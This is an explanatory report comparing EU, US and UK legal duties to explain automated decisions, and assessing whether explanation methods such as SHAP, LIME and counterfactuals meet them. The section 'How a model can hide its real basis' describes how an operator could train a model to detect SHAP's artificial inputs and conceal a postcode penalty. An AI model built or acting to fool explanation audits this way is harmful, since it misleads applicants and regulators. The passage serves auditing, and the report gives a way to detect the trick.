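The most detailed official guidance on these duties is a 31-page draft on the right to an explanation, which the Dutch AP published in April 2026 and opened for comment until 26 May. The final guidance, which may differ from the draft, was due later in 2026, according to *The Right to an Explanation in Automated Decision Making*, CPDP's programme entry for a conference workshop the AP held in May.

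According to Hogan Lovells' summary, *Dutch DPA draft guidelines on the right to explanation in ADM* (2026), the draft distinguishes two kinds of explanation. Every operator that makes automated decisions must give a general explanation without being asked, usually before the decision. It covers the kinds of data the system may use and how much each factor usually counts. The phone company could put this explanation beside its application form.

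The specific explanation is about one person's decision, and the operator gives it on request. It has to cover:

- the personal data that served as factors in the decision;
- the essential parts of the algorithm, including how the factors weighed in this case and any intermediate steps, such as a score or a category;
- how the data led to the decision.

For the refused applicant, this would mean adding the score, the threshold and the points for each factor to the short letter. That sounds close to the level of detail that the Court of Justice considered too much for one person to take in. The AP's solution is to present the information in layers, so that the applicant first sees the company's decision, the data that mattered most and their rights, and can then click through to a fuller account.

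Operators normally have one month to answer a request. PPC Land's *Dutch DPA opens consultation on explaining automated decisions to individuals* (2026) reports that they may take up to two more months for complex requests if they tell the person about the extension within the first month.

The draft is also strict about wording, citing an Amsterdam court's ruling that "may", "could" and "possibly" are too unclear for an explanation. An applicant told that payment history "may have affected" the result still doesn't know whether it did. The AP gives the example of a letter telling someone they were refused a loan because they scored high on "FEAT_1_V.0.1". It would prefer the letter to say that the amount they requested had the most influence on the refusal.

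The draft allows both feature attributions and counterfactuals, although the AP warns that operators may have to supplement them. Before using an opaque system, operators must also establish whether they will be able to explain its decisions.

Most importantly for language-model agents, the AP does not accept a model's own account of its answer as a valid explanation under the GDPR. Its example is a model that gives 3 as the square root of 9 and explains that 3 times 3 is 9. This supports the answer but doesn't describe how the model produced it. The hint experiments raise the same concern. Even so, the draft is no more lenient toward operators that use language models.

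An operator may shorten an explanation to protect a trade secret or to stop people from gaming the system, but only if it identifies a concrete risk. It must still explain as much as it can, and tell the person that it has left something out and why. It must also tell them that they can complain to the AP and go to court.

In a Finnish case described in the draft, a lender automatically refused a man a loan. He asked for an explanation and learned that he would have received the loan if he had been a woman or if his first language had been Swedish. A general list of factors might have included sex and language without showing that a difference in either would have changed the decision.

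In an AP survey of 1,480 Dutch residents, nearly two in five did not know they could ask for a human to intervene in an automated decision. The phone company's letter would therefore need to mention this right as well as the reasons for the refusal.

PPC Land reports that in early 2026 Spain's data-protection authority published guidance on the privacy risks of agentic AI, warning that the way agents reach decisions can make significant explainability harder to achieve. The GDPR applies the same test to agents as to other software, based on whether a decision was solely automated and how seriously it affected someone.

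### The Uber fine

In August 2026 the AP fined Uber €824,990,000 over automated decisions about its drivers. The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* and the French regulator CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026) confirm the amount and the main findings. The case began with complaints from 171 drivers in France, but the AP handled it because Uber has its European headquarters in the Netherlands.

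The AP found that between 2018 and 2022 Uber's software blocked drivers' accounts without human involvement. It blocked drivers temporarily for suspected fraud, and temporarily or permanently if their customer ratings were too low. Blocked drivers could not earn money through Uber. The AP also found that Uber had told drivers too little about these automated decisions. The AP says Uber has stopped the practices. Uber has appealed against the fine, so a court may still reduce or overturn it.

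The fine comes to about 1.85% of Uber's worldwide turnover in 2025, against a maximum of 4%. The published summaries don't show how much of it was for the automated decisions and how much for the missing information, so it is hard to know what an operator would pay for poor explanations alone.

The AP's main objection to Uber's conduct was that software had taken decisions that a person should have looked at first, so better explanations would not have been enough to make it lawful. An operator has to establish that one of the three exceptions in Article 22 applies before it considers how to word the explanation. The phone company would probably argue that it needs an automated decision in order to offer a contract. That argument would be easier to make if it handled thousands of online applications a day than if it handled 20.

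### Article 86 of the AI Act

The GDPR's special rules on automated decisions mostly don't apply when a person is meaningfully involved in the decision. The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act, which regulates AI systems according to the risks they create, covers some of these decisions.

Under the EU AI Act's *Article 86*, a person can ask for an explanation if three conditions hold:

1. A "deployer", the Act's word for an organisation that uses an AI system, took a decision on the basis of the system's output. A member of staff may have taken the final decision.
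2. The system is on the Act's list of high-risk uses, Annex III, which includes recruitment, education and judging people's creditworthiness. Article 86 does not cover the systems in point 2 of the list, which are for critical infrastructure.
3. The decision has legal effects or affects the person about as seriously, and the person considers that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights.

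The deployer must then give "clear and meaningful explanations" of the part the system played in the decision and of the main elements of the decision itself. This differs from the explanation in the Dun & Bradstreet case, which is about how a system used someone's data. If a phone company's agent recommended a refusal and a worker confirmed it, the company would have to explain how much the worker relied on the agent and what the refusal was based on. Describing only the agent's score or only the worker's reasons would not be enough.

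EU and national laws can restrict the Article 86 right to an explanation, which applies only where EU law does not already provide it. Someone whom an agent refused without human involvement would therefore mainly rely on the GDPR. Article 86 matters most to people when a human made the decision about them with an AI system's advice.

#### Has Article 86 taken effect?

Most of the Act's provisions, including the right to an explanation in Article 86, were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. Shortly before that date, the EU postponed many of the rules for high-risk systems, which raises the question of whether it also postponed Article 86.

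As written, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), usually known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, does not postpone Article 86 of the AI Act. It postpones Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, until 2 December 2027 for the stand-alone systems on the Annex III list, but Article 86 is in Chapter IX. Its amendments follow the order of the Act and skip from Article 77 to Article 95. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* (2026), a law firm's summary, also states that the general date of 2 August 2026 remains unchanged.

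The right may nevertheless have little practical effect until the end of 2027, for two reasons. The first is that Article 86 applies only to high-risk systems, and the rule that classifies Annex III systems as high-risk has been postponed. An operator could argue that no system is legally high-risk until that rule applies. An affected person could answer that Article 86 refers directly to the Annex III list, and that lawmakers could easily have postponed the right if they had wanted to.

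The second reason is harder to answer. Under the amended Article 111, the Act covers high-risk systems that were on the market or in use before 2 December 2027 only if their design changes significantly after that date. Read literally, this exempts existing systems from everything in the Act except its outright bans, so their operators would not owe an explanation under Article 86. A phone company that deployed its agent in 2026 could rely on this exemption until it significantly changed the agent's design after that date. Public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to make their systems comply.

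How long this exemption lasts will depend on what counts as a significant change. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) explains that further copies of an existing system also qualify, but only if its design stays the same. Operators of language-model agents often replace the underlying model with a newer one, and a regulator might well consider that significant.

The postponement also delays the duty in Article 26 for deployers to tell people when a high-risk system makes or helps make decisions about them. Even if the right to an explanation in Article 86 already applies as written, applicants may not learn from the company that they have anything to ask about.

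### The proposal to rewrite Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR to recast Article 22 as a list of conditions under which operators may make automated decisions. According to PPC Land, the new text would explicitly allow operators to automate a decision even if a human could have made it.

The phone company would then no longer have to show why its staff couldn't handle applications. PPC Land also suggests that the AP's analysis of Uber would have been different under the new text. The Dutch government warned in November 2025 that some of the wider changes in the package went beyond simplification and threatened core principles of data protection.

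The Digital Omnibus on AI amended the AI Act and two product safety laws but not the GDPR. Article 22 of the GDPR still applied unchanged when Rijo described the rules in mid-October 2026, so operators should plan for the current rules, including the Dun & Bradstreet judgment.

### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

The United States has no general law on explaining automated decisions, but since the 1970s it has required creditors to give reasons when they refuse credit. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, apply to every creditor, whether a person, a formula or an agent made the decision.

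A creditor must normally notify an applicant within 30 days of receiving a complete application. If it refuses credit, it must either give the specific reasons or tell the applicant that they can ask for them within 60 days. If the applicant asks, the creditor has 30 days to reply. A placebic letter would also be unlawful under Regulation B, because it isn't enough to state that the applicant failed to reach the required score or did not meet the creditor's internal standards.

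The official commentary on Regulation B requires creditors to give their real reasons. If a creditor used a scoring system, it may list only factors that the system scored, and it may not omit a principal reason because the applicant would find it strange. In the commentary's example, the creditor must disclose the age of a car if that was a principal reason, even if its connection to repaying a loan is unclear.

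It also suggests two ways to choose the principal reasons from a score. The creditor can pick the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average applicant, or furthest below people who only just passed. With the phone company's formula, the first method ranks the factors in the same order as the feature attribution for the score. The second could rank them differently, and the creditor may use either method.

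However, the applicant gets less detail than in Europe, where the Court of Justice requires an account of the procedure as well as the reasons. Regulation B requires only a few true reasons. A creditor can write "length of residence" without saying it was too short, and doesn't have to explain how the factor counted or what would have changed the result.

In September 2023 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal regulator responsible for Regulation B, issued a circular on credit decisions made with AI. Creditors often pick reasons from a sample form, and the Bureau warned them not to choose the closest match if it did not specifically describe the real reason. A circular only interprets the law, and the duty to give accurate reasons comes from Regulation B.

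The Fair Credit Reporting Act, a second federal law, would help the applicant whose credit file belonged to someone else. It requires a company that refuses someone because of a credit report to name the bureau that supplied the report, and to tell the person that they can get a free copy and dispute any errors.

### Colorado and California from 2027

From 1 January 2027, two states will extend explanation duties beyond credit decisions. Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024. X.AI sued to block it in April 2026, and the federal government asked to join the case on X.AI's side. Colorado then repealed the law before it took effect.

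*Colorado Repeals and Replaces Its AI Act* (Levi and Ghaemmaghami, 2026) describes the replacement law, SB 26-189, which the governor signed on 14 May 2026. The law covers decisions on education, employment, housing, lending and financial services, insurance, health care and government services. Phone contracts are not on the list, so the law would cover the phone company only if Colorado treated its contracts as a form of lending.

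The law applies when an automated system "materially influences" a decision, so a company can't escape it by having a person sign off. If the result is bad for the consumer, the company must give them three things within 30 days:

- a description in plain language of the decision and of the part the system played in it;
- instructions for getting more information about the system, as far as its developer has supplied any;
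- an explanation of the consumer's rights.

Those rights include seeing the personal data behind the decision and correcting any errors in it. Consumers can also ask for a meaningful human review, to the extent that this is commercially reasonable. The reviewer must be trained and able to overturn the decision.

It isn't yet clear how much the description must reveal. A company could describe a refusal and its system's part in it without giving the reason. The state's attorney general must adopt rules on the contents of the disclosure by 1 January 2027, and the law's start depends on those rules. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation. Until 2030, companies will usually first get 60 days to correct a violation.

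California's privacy regulator finalised rules in July 2025 on using automated technology for significant decisions in areas such as lending, housing, education, employment and health care. A business must tell people before it uses the technology for such a decision. It must then tell anyone who asks why it used the technology, how the technology processed their data to produce its output, and how the output affected the decision.

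California's rules don't apply if a person who knows how to interpret the output reviews it together with other relevant information and has the authority to change the decision. Just signing off on the output isn't enough. An employer whose recruiters meet all these conditions could therefore owe an explanation in Colorado but not in California.

### The United Kingdom

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR when it left the EU but has since relaxed its rules on automated decisions. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D, which have applied since 5 February 2026. Operators may now take significant decisions automatically as long as they provide safeguards. Stricter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as information about health or ethnicity.

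The safeguards still include a limited form of explanation. An operator must give people information about significant automated decisions it has taken about them, and let them respond, obtain human intervention and contest the result. As in the EU, these duties apply only if no person was meaningfully involved in the decision. The Dun & Bradstreet judgment does not bind British courts, although they may take it into account. A British applicant therefore has a weaker claim than an EU applicant to know the procedure that a company actually applied.

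### The duties compared

| Law | Who must explain | To whom | When | What | Does human involvement remove the duty? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Articles 13–15 and 22 | The operator, and sometimes the company that supplied the score | The person the decision is about | In general terms when it collects the data; specifically, within a month of a request | The procedure and principles actually applied to the person's data, and the result | Generally yes, if it is meaningful |
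| AI Act, Article 86 | The organisation that uses a high-risk system | A person who considers that the decision harmed them | On request; in force since 2 August 2026, but probably of little effect before December 2027 | The system's part in the decision and the decision's main elements | No |
| Regulation B (US) | The creditor | The refused applicant | With the refusal, or within 30 days of a request | The specific principal reasons | No |
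| Colorado SB 26-189 | The company that uses the system | A consumer who gets a bad result | Within 30 days, from 1 January 2027 | The decision, the system's part in it and the consumer's rights | No, if the system materially influenced the decision |
| California's rules | The business that uses the technology | A consumer who asks | Before use and on request, from 1 January 2027 | The purpose, the logic, and how the output affected the decision | Yes, if the person understands the output, reviews it and can change the decision |
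| UK GDPR, Articles 22A–22D | The operator | The person the decision is about | After a significant automated decision | Information about the decision and a way to contest it | Yes, if it is meaningful |

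## Can today's methods produce the explanation the law requires?

The laws differ in detail, but an explanation that met the strictest of them would have four properties. It would be faithful, because the Court of Justice of the European Union requires an explanation of the procedure "actually applied" and US creditors must give their real reasons. It would be specific, telling the refused applicant what counted in their own case. It would also be intelligible to someone without technical training, and usable, helping the applicant contest the decision if something had gone wrong.

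The phone company could give four kinds of explanation, which compare as follows:

| | Faithful | Specific | Intelligible | Usable for contesting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature attribution | Yes, if the calculation is accurate and the company states the reference point | Yes, if the company calculates it for this applicant | Not until someone turns the numbers into words | Partly: it shows which data counted, but not what would reverse the refusal |
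| Counterfactual | Yes, for the change it describes | Yes | Usually | Yes, if the change involves the disputed fact |
| Plan-based explanation | Yes, apart from preferences inferred from the agent's choices | Yes | Yes | Yes, if it includes the agent's beliefs and rules |
| Language model's own account | Not reliably | It appears so | Yes | Only if it gives the real reason |

An attribution isn't specific to one applicant if the company reports an average across all of them. Górski notes in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026) that a model might give income half the weight on average even though credit history decided one person's case.

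Plan-based explanations come closest to having all four properties. An agent with a written plan could report that it believed the applicant had missed a payment, and that its rules allow no deposit after a missed payment. The applicant could then dispute the belief or the rule. But most current agents have no such plan, and even with one, the explanation wouldn't show where the belief came from.

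A language model's account of its own decision is the easiest kind of explanation to read but the least reliable. The company could still use a language model to put reasons into words after establishing them another way. Pratama and Tseng (2026) tested this in *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* with a credit-scoring system built on 32,581 loan applications. The system calculated which four factors mattered most to a decision and whether each raised or lowered the applicant's risk, and a small language model turned these results into two or three sentences. In one case they checked, the text described three of the four factors as raising the risk when the system had calculated that they lowered it.

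One case isn't enough to estimate an error rate, and a larger model would probably make this mistake less often. But an applicant could not detect the mistake, and it occurred even though the prompt had the usual safeguards, such as a short list of factors and a ban on numbers. Pratama and Tseng conclude that operators have to check the text after the model writes it. A program can do part of this by confirming that every factor in the letter was on the list and that the letter correctly states whether it helped or hurt the application.

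### How lawyers and researchers have assessed the methods

Different laws require different properties of an explanation, so "legally compliant" is a poor label for an explanation method. In *How Should AI Decisions Be Explained?*, Fresz, Dubovitskaya and colleagues (2024) derived requirements from several areas of European and German law, including fiduciary duties, data protection, and product safety and liability. They found that the required properties varied by area and that existing methods did not fully provide them, with the largest gaps in faithfulness and in estimates of how certain an explanation is. A company director who has to judge whether an AI system's advice is plausible may need such an estimate more than a refused applicant does.

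In *The explanation dialogues*, State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues (2025) showed legal experts several explanations of a bank's automated credit decisions, including SHAP attributions and contrastive examples. They collected nine valid questionnaires and held six interviews. The experts found the explanations hard to understand and lacking in information, and the researchers could not conclude that any one method complied with the GDPR. Whether an explanation seemed compliant depended largely on whether it would help people exercise their rights.

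That is a very small group, and a well-written letter might have done better than a method's raw output. But these people work on AI and law, so most refused applicants would probably find the same charts at least as difficult.

Technical researchers usually measure other things. In a mapping of technical properties to legal ones, Bringas Colmenarejo, State and Comandé (2025), in *How should an explanation be?*, list five technical properties:

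- complexity, or how easy the explanation is to understand;
- fidelity, or how closely it matches the model's outputs;
- accuracy, or how well it predicts the true outcome for new cases;
- robustness, or whether similar cases get similar explanations;
- homogeneity, or whether it is equally faithful for different groups, such as men and women.

None of these metrics measures whether an explanation helps someone contest a decision. Researchers also often calculate fidelity as the share of decisions that an explanation predicts correctly, which is a weaker standard than the faithfulness the law requires. The rule "refuse anyone with a missed payment" might predict 95% of the phone agent's decisions and still be the wrong explanation for an applicant who was refused because their address didn't match their file.

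*Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul, 2026) scored ten methods against specific articles of the AI Act. For Article 86, the right to an explanation, a method's score is the average of its marks for faithfulness, robustness and brevity. SHAP came first with 0.80, from marks of 1.0, 0.8 and 0.6 respectively. DiCE, a counterfactual method, works out at 0.67. LIME, which fits a simple formula to the model's outputs around one case, works out at 0.40 because its explanations can change from run to run and are easy to manipulate.

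The marks are judgements. ChatGPT proposed a first set, and the researchers changed every mark after reviewing the literature. They warn that a high score doesn't prove compliance. A more basic limitation is that their list of properties, like the earlier one, doesn't cover contesting a decision. A method can therefore rank first but be little help to an applicant who thinks the refusal was a mistake.

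### Can an explanation show that a decision was wrong?

Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) argue in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* that the most popular methods can't show this. They say a decision can be wrong because it misjudges the person, for example by refusing someone who would have paid, or because the person's correct data doesn't support it at the level of risk the company has chosen to accept.

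Suppose the applicant learns that they would have got the contract with €20 more income a month. They might reasonably object that two people so alike should get the same answer. If that is right, one of the two answers must be wrong, but it could be the acceptance of the hypothetical applicant with the higher income. The explanation therefore doesn't show that the refusal was a mistake.

Freiesleben and colleagues prove similar results for LIME and Anchors. LIME might show that a higher income lowers an applicant's chances, which suggests that the model's estimates are wrong for this applicant or similar ones. But correcting those estimates might not reverse the refusal. Anchors finds a short rule that nearly always gives the same decision in similar cases, and it too can reveal only that some decision among those cases is wrong. Most models make some errors, so this is weak evidence against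 any particular refusal.

The mathematics is sound, but it covers only what people can infer from an explanation combined with a general intuition about how such decisions should work. An applicant may also know facts that the company doesn't. If the company writes that it would have accepted them without the missed payment, and they can prove that the payment was someone else's, they have what they need to overturn the refusal. Freiesleben and colleagues also set aside discrimination. In the Finnish case described by the Dutch authority, a counterfactual revealed that the lender would have approved the man if he had been a woman, and he didn't need to show that he would have repaid the loan.

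The greater practical problem is that the error may be in data the explanation doesn't mention. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) makes this criticism, describing counterfactuals as an inefficient way to find errors in data or computation. For example, suppose an applicant did miss a payment, but the company's records also list their 16 years at the same address as one. The nearest counterfactual is still "no missed payment", which the applicant knows they can't dispute. Yet with the correct address history, their score would be 51 instead of 36, and the agent would accept them.

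The paper suggests letting people test a limited number of changes they choose themselves. Freiesleben and colleagues propose something similar and would also show people the data the company used. This applicant could then spot the wrong figure, enter the right one and see the decision change.

Freiesleben and colleagues recommend two further kinds of evidence. One is how other, equally good models would have decided. Suppose the company could have trained ten models that were equally accurate overall and differed only in arbitrary choices, such as random starting values. Six would refuse this applicant and four would accept them. Whichever answer is right, at least four of the models are wrong, so a model picked at random from the ten has at least a 40% chance of being wrong about this person. That is a good reason to have a person review the refusal, though it doesn't prove the refusal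 was a mistake.

The other is relevant information the model never considered, such as years of on-time rent payments. The applicant has to supply this evidence, and the company needs someone who can weigh it.

Freiesleben and colleagues say that the GDPR arguably already gives people rights to all this. The Dun & Bradstreet judgment supports them on access to personal data, and its suggestion about changes in the data comes at least close to letting people test changes to their own data. The judgment does not require a company to train nine more models.

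### Is a technical explanation a "regulatory fiction"?

Górski uses this phrase for explanations that formally comply with transparency rules but have no real effect. He bases his argument on the difference between how someone reaches a decision and how they justify it. A judge has to set out the facts, the relevant law and an argument that connects them, all of which a higher court can check, but doesn't have to describe the brain activity behind the decision. Górski thinks a lender should justify its decisions in the same way, and that even the source code and every weight in the model would not give a consumer knowledge they could act on.

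His evidence comes mainly from lawyers. In earlier research that he cites, lawyers who saw text with the most influential passages highlighted were unsure what to make of it, because they were used to working with facts and arguments. Tax lawyers reacted similarly. This supports the claim that raw technical output is a poor explanation for people outside the field. The Court of Justice assumed the same when it held that a complex formula isn't enough. But the evidence doesn't show that a plain counterfactual would fail, since anyone can understand a technical explanation such as "Without the missed payment, we would have accepted you."

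A justification can also hide the real cause of a decision, which a technical explanation can help reveal. Suppose a sales manager's remark led the phone agent to refuse an applicant whose credit file was poor anyway. The company could write a sound justification from the file alone, and the applicant would never learn about the remark. We accept this risk with judges partly because nobody can rerun a judge's decision with one remark removed, but a company can do this with its agent. Górski's proposal therefore works best as an addition to a technical explanation. The letter should give the factors that actually led to the refusal, then explain why the company's policy treats them as grounds for refusal. Górski also wants both included, although he puts much more weight on the justification.

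Some critics also blame the research. According to SmarterArticles' *The Hollow Explanation* (2026), a systematic review by Fresz, Dubovitskaya and Huber found that academic work meant to connect law and explainable AI mostly fails to do so. Wider research habits make this plausible. *Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods* (2026) used a language model to classify 617 papers from three leading machine-learning conferences and found that 77% proposed a new method. Freiesleben and colleagues found very few technical papers that discuss contesting a decision in any detail. There are exceptions, such as the work by Sovrano and colleagues, which starts from the text of the law. But scoring methods against legal articles does not test whether a refused applicant can use the result.

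### When two methods give different reasons

An operator that wants to report the real reasons for a decision may find that two sound methods give different ones. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) gives an example based on US credit notices. A short credit history and heavy use of existing credit together add 4 points to an applicant's risk, but neither adds anything alone. Late payments add 3 points and recent credit inquiries add 2.5.

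| Factor | Share of the blame (Shapley) | Fall in risk if only this factor improves |
|---|---|---|
| Short credit history | 2 | 4 |
| Heavy use of existing credit | 2 | 4 |
| Late payments | 3 | 3 |
| Recent credit inquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 |

If the notice has room for two reasons, the Shapley method selects late payments and inquiries, while a method that changes one factor at a time selects the other two. Both calculations describe the model correctly. But if the figure for credit use is a reporting error, the Shapley notice gives the applicant no reason to check it, even though correcting it would help more than changing either factor listed.

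Changing one factor at a time isn't always better. Suppose a penalty applies if an applicant has either of two problems, and this applicant has both. Fixing only one leaves the penalty in place, so this method attributes the penalty to neither. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the choice of method depends on what the notice is for, and that US rules don't settle which to use. The federal regulator withdrew its circulars on AI credit decisions in 2025, but creditors must still disclose the factors that actually affected the decision.

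The Shapley procedure in this example comes from researchers at Wells Fargo, a US bank that later applied to patent it. It compares the applicant with an approved reference profile, and the choice of profile also affects the explanation. The researchers' illustration used a profile with favourable values on every factor. Shanklin and colleagues argue for using an applicant who only just qualified, because the notice should tell applicants where they fell short of approval.

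Disagreement like this is common. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) cites an older comparison of six methods where the typical rank correlation between methods was below 0.5. It argues that many of these methods disagree because they calculate different quantities, so researchers should first check that the methods use the same output and reference point. *GRANITE* (2026) traces disagreements mainly to differences in how methods treat factors that act together, as in the credit example, and factors that tend to occur together, such as age and length of credit history.

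More recent results on credit data are no more reassuring. Pratama and Tseng found that SHAP and LIME shared eight of their ten most important features on average, but with only 17 features in total, two random lists would share about six. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.43, which was not statistically significant. In their system, whether income counted for or against an applicant also varied almost at random.

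Changing the model can also change the explanation, even when the prediction stays the same. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) compared models that made the same prediction about the same case, in 93,510 pairs across 20 datasets. In 76.8% of the pairs, the models' explanations differed in at least one of their top three features, and in 8.0% they shared none of the three. In one illustration, a person's sex is among the top three features for one model but not for the other, so an audit would flag only the first model.

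These explanations can all be faithful, because the models work differently. But the operator chooses both the model and the explanation method, so a company that compares several methods after a complaint can send the applicant whichever explanation is least embarrassing. It can avoid suspicion of this by fixing the method and the reference point before it makes any decisions, and by recording why it chose them.

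### How a model can hide its real basis

A dishonest operator can go further and design the model to fool the explanation method. SHAP and LIME send a model many artificial cases, some of which look nothing like real ones. Pratama and Tseng note that an operator can exploit this difference against both methods. Researchers have known about the weakness for years, but it still affects what an auditor can conclude.

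Suppose the phone company secretly takes 20 points off every applicant from a certain postcode. It also trains the agent to recognise the artificial mixtures of two people's data that SHAP creates, and to leave out the penalty for them. The model now has four inputs: income, years at the address, missed payments and postcode. SHAP switches them one at a time from the average applicant's values to the real applicant's. Every case before the last switch is a mixture, so the penalty appears only when the final input changes, and SHAP attributes the penalty to that input.

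Each input comes last in a quarter of the possible orders, so the postcode, income, years at the address and missed payments each get 5 of the 20 points. With 30 inputs, the postcode would get less than one point, and the explanation would barely show it even though the calculation is accurate.

Sovrano and colleagues give LIME the lowest possible mark for resistance to manipulation but give SHAP four out of five. That seems generous, since the same kind of attack can work on SHAP. Counterfactual searches are easier to manipulate because the operator has to decide which inputs the search may change. The operator could exclude the postcode, for example, on the grounds that applicants can't easily move house.

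An auditor can catch this trick by sending the live agent two realistic applications that differ only in the postcode. If the agent treated them as artificial, it would risk making mistakes about real applicants too. The auditor needs access to the system that makes the decisions, because an operator could keep a cleaner copy for auditors.

### The firm that owes the explanation may not have it

Even an honest operator can explain only what it knows. The phone company that refused CK had relied on Dun & Bradstreet's assessment, and CK spent years pursuing Dun & Bradstreet for an explanation. Górski notes that responsibility for building and using a model is often split between firms, each of which may know only how its own part works. The obstacles include technical problems and poor communication as well as trade secrets.

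Courts face the same problem when they use AI systems. The dissertation *Enabling contestation* warns that outside developers' trade secrets could prevent courts from explaining what a system did, and recommends that courts address this during development. Górski cites COMPAS, a program that US courts have used to predict whether defendants will reoffend. Judges accepted that its method could remain secret as long as there were separate reasons for the decision.

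Agents make the chain longer. The phone company's agent might call a credit bureau, an address checker and a fraud-detection service, then use a rented language model to weigh their replies. If the fraud service returns "high risk" and the agent refuses the applicant, the company can see this in its log and report it truthfully, but the applicant still won't know why the service rated them high risk. The service might have relied on an error in another firm's database that neither the phone company nor the applicant can see.

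The law doesn't fully close this gap. The SCHUFA judgment applies to a supplier only if the operator relies heavily on the supplier's score. If an agent weighs replies from four services, each service could argue that its reply was not decisive. The phone company would still have to explain the refusal, without the information to do so properly.

The AI Act will help in some cases by requiring firms that provide high-risk systems to tell operators how to interpret the output. But the EU has postponed this duty for stand-alone systems, as *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes. Until it applies, much depends on contracts. For its decisions, an operator could use only services whose providers agree to supply a reason with each reply, announce changes to the model and cooperate with regulators.

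### Readable models, records and inspection

One response is to avoid models that need a separate explanation method. Pratama and Tseng cite the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, who argues that high-stakes decisions should use models people can understand directly. The phone company's original formula is such a model. Because each factor adds or subtracts points independently, Shapley's method and changing one factor at a time give the same contributions to the score. Anyone with access to the formula can also see whether it uses the postcode.

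A more complex model may improve a lender's decisions only slightly, although the usual objection to readable models is that they are less accurate. Pratama and Tseng write that lenders are unwilling to give up the advantage that complex models have over simple formulas. Their own system, which combined five models, was clearly better at ranking applicants by risk than the best single model. At the threshold it used for decisions, however, it caught only six more of 1,422 defaulters than a well-tuned random forest and reduced estimated losses by less than 2%. A random forest combines many decision trees and isn't readable either, so this doesn't prove that a simple formula would do as well. But a company should compare simple and complex models on actual decisions before it concludes that it needs one it can't explain.

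Many lenders seem to have reached a similar view. Research cited by Górski found that banks tend to use simpler models if they are accurate enough. A language-model agent can still read the form and write to the applicant while a readable formula makes the decision. But State and colleagues point out that even simpler models can be too complex for ordinary people, so applicants would still need a letter. And if one input is a credit bureau score, the formula shows how much the score counted but not how the bureau calculated it.

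Records help with that missing part. For each refusal, the company should save the data used, every reply from an outside service, the versions of the model and rules, and the options the agent had. It has to save these records at the time of the decision, because a bureau may correct a file and a supplier may replace its model before the applicant complains. The company could then show which reply led to the refusal, and the applicant would at least know which firm to ask next.

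Inspection is the remaining option for information that the applicant is not allowed to see. A data-protection authority or court can receive a formula that the company regards as a trade secret, and the AI Act lets market surveillance authorities obtain source code in some circumstances. Source code would not help most consumers, as Górski rightly says, but inspectors can use it. They can also compare the letter with the model, repeat the calculation and submit pairs of realistic applications to look for a hidden rule.

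Authorities need to inspect the suppliers as well. An authority that examines only the phone company's agent could confirm that the agent refused the applicant because of the fraud warning, but not whether the warning was about the right person.

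## Where do the four goals conflict in design, and what can a designer do?

Once a company knows why its agent refused someone, it still has to decide what to tell them. The phone applicant needed 50 points but scored 36, after losing 15 for a missed payment. Suppose the missed payment belongs to someone else with the same name, and the company hasn't noticed. The company could send any of these four explanations, all of which match what the agent did.

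A short, friendly reason:

> Thank you for applying. We're sorry that we can't offer you a contract at the moment because of your payment history. We hope to hear from you again.

A full list of factors:

> Applicants start with 40 points and need 50. Your income of €2,000 a month added 10 points, and your one year at your address added 1. One missed payment took away 15. Your total was 36.

A counterfactual:

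> We refused your application because your credit file shows a missed payment. Without it, we would have accepted you.

Arguments for and against the decision, with the evidence attached:

> The reason for refusing you is that your credit file shows a missed payment of €45 to an electricity company in May. The reason against is that it is the only missed payment on the file, and without it we would have accepted you. You have also had the same job for six years, but our system does not take this into account. We attach the entry from the file, with the account holder's year of birth and part of their postcode. Please tell us if it isn't yours.

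| | Calibrated trust | Compliance with EU law | Understanding | Satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short, friendly reason | Poor: there is nothing to check | No: it leaves out how the agent used the applicant's data | Poor | Probably good, at least at first |
| Full list of factors | Fair: the wrong entry is there, among the right ones | Probably, if the applicant can follow it | Good with three factors, poor with thirty | Mixed: some people want every reason and others find a list tiring |
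| Counterfactual | Good here, because the decisive fact is the wrong one | Probably, with a short account of the procedure | Good for one change, poor for any other | Probably good if the applicant can do something about it |
| For and against, with evidence | Best: the applicant can see that the payment isn't theirs | Probably, if it marks which arguments counted | Good for this case, less so for the agent in general | Uncertain: it is longer and invites an argument |

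Nobody has tested these letters against each other, so the ratings are inferences from experiments on similar explanations. Some of that evidence is weak. For example, people in the experiment by Palod and colleagues accepted wrong answers least often when they saw arguments for and against, but the margin could be due to chance.

The last letter borrows from "evaluative AI", which Warren and colleagues describe as giving people evidence for and against each possible outcome instead of recommending one. A refusal letter can't leave the outcome open because the company has already decided. It also has to separate the arguments that affected the decision from those that didn't, or the applicant will think the agent considered their six years in the same job.

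### Pleasing people and giving the real reason

A company that chose its letters by satisfaction score might well choose the friendly one. If it found that letters citing a short credit history drew fewer complaints than letters citing missed payments, the same procedure would lead it to give people a false reason.

Honesty doesn't always reduce trust, however. *Towards Mitigating Fabricated Consensus* (2026) compared two ways of reporting a debate between AI agents. An ordinary summary tended to invent a compromise, while the alternative stated openly that the agents disagreed. Two thirds of the 33 participants found the ordinary summaries more fluent and diplomatic. But when the agents were deadlocked, three quarters recognised the open report as more faithful to the evidence, and they trusted it more (3.27 against 2.45 on a five-point scale). In another scenario, about allocating energy,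 participants trusted the two reports about equally.

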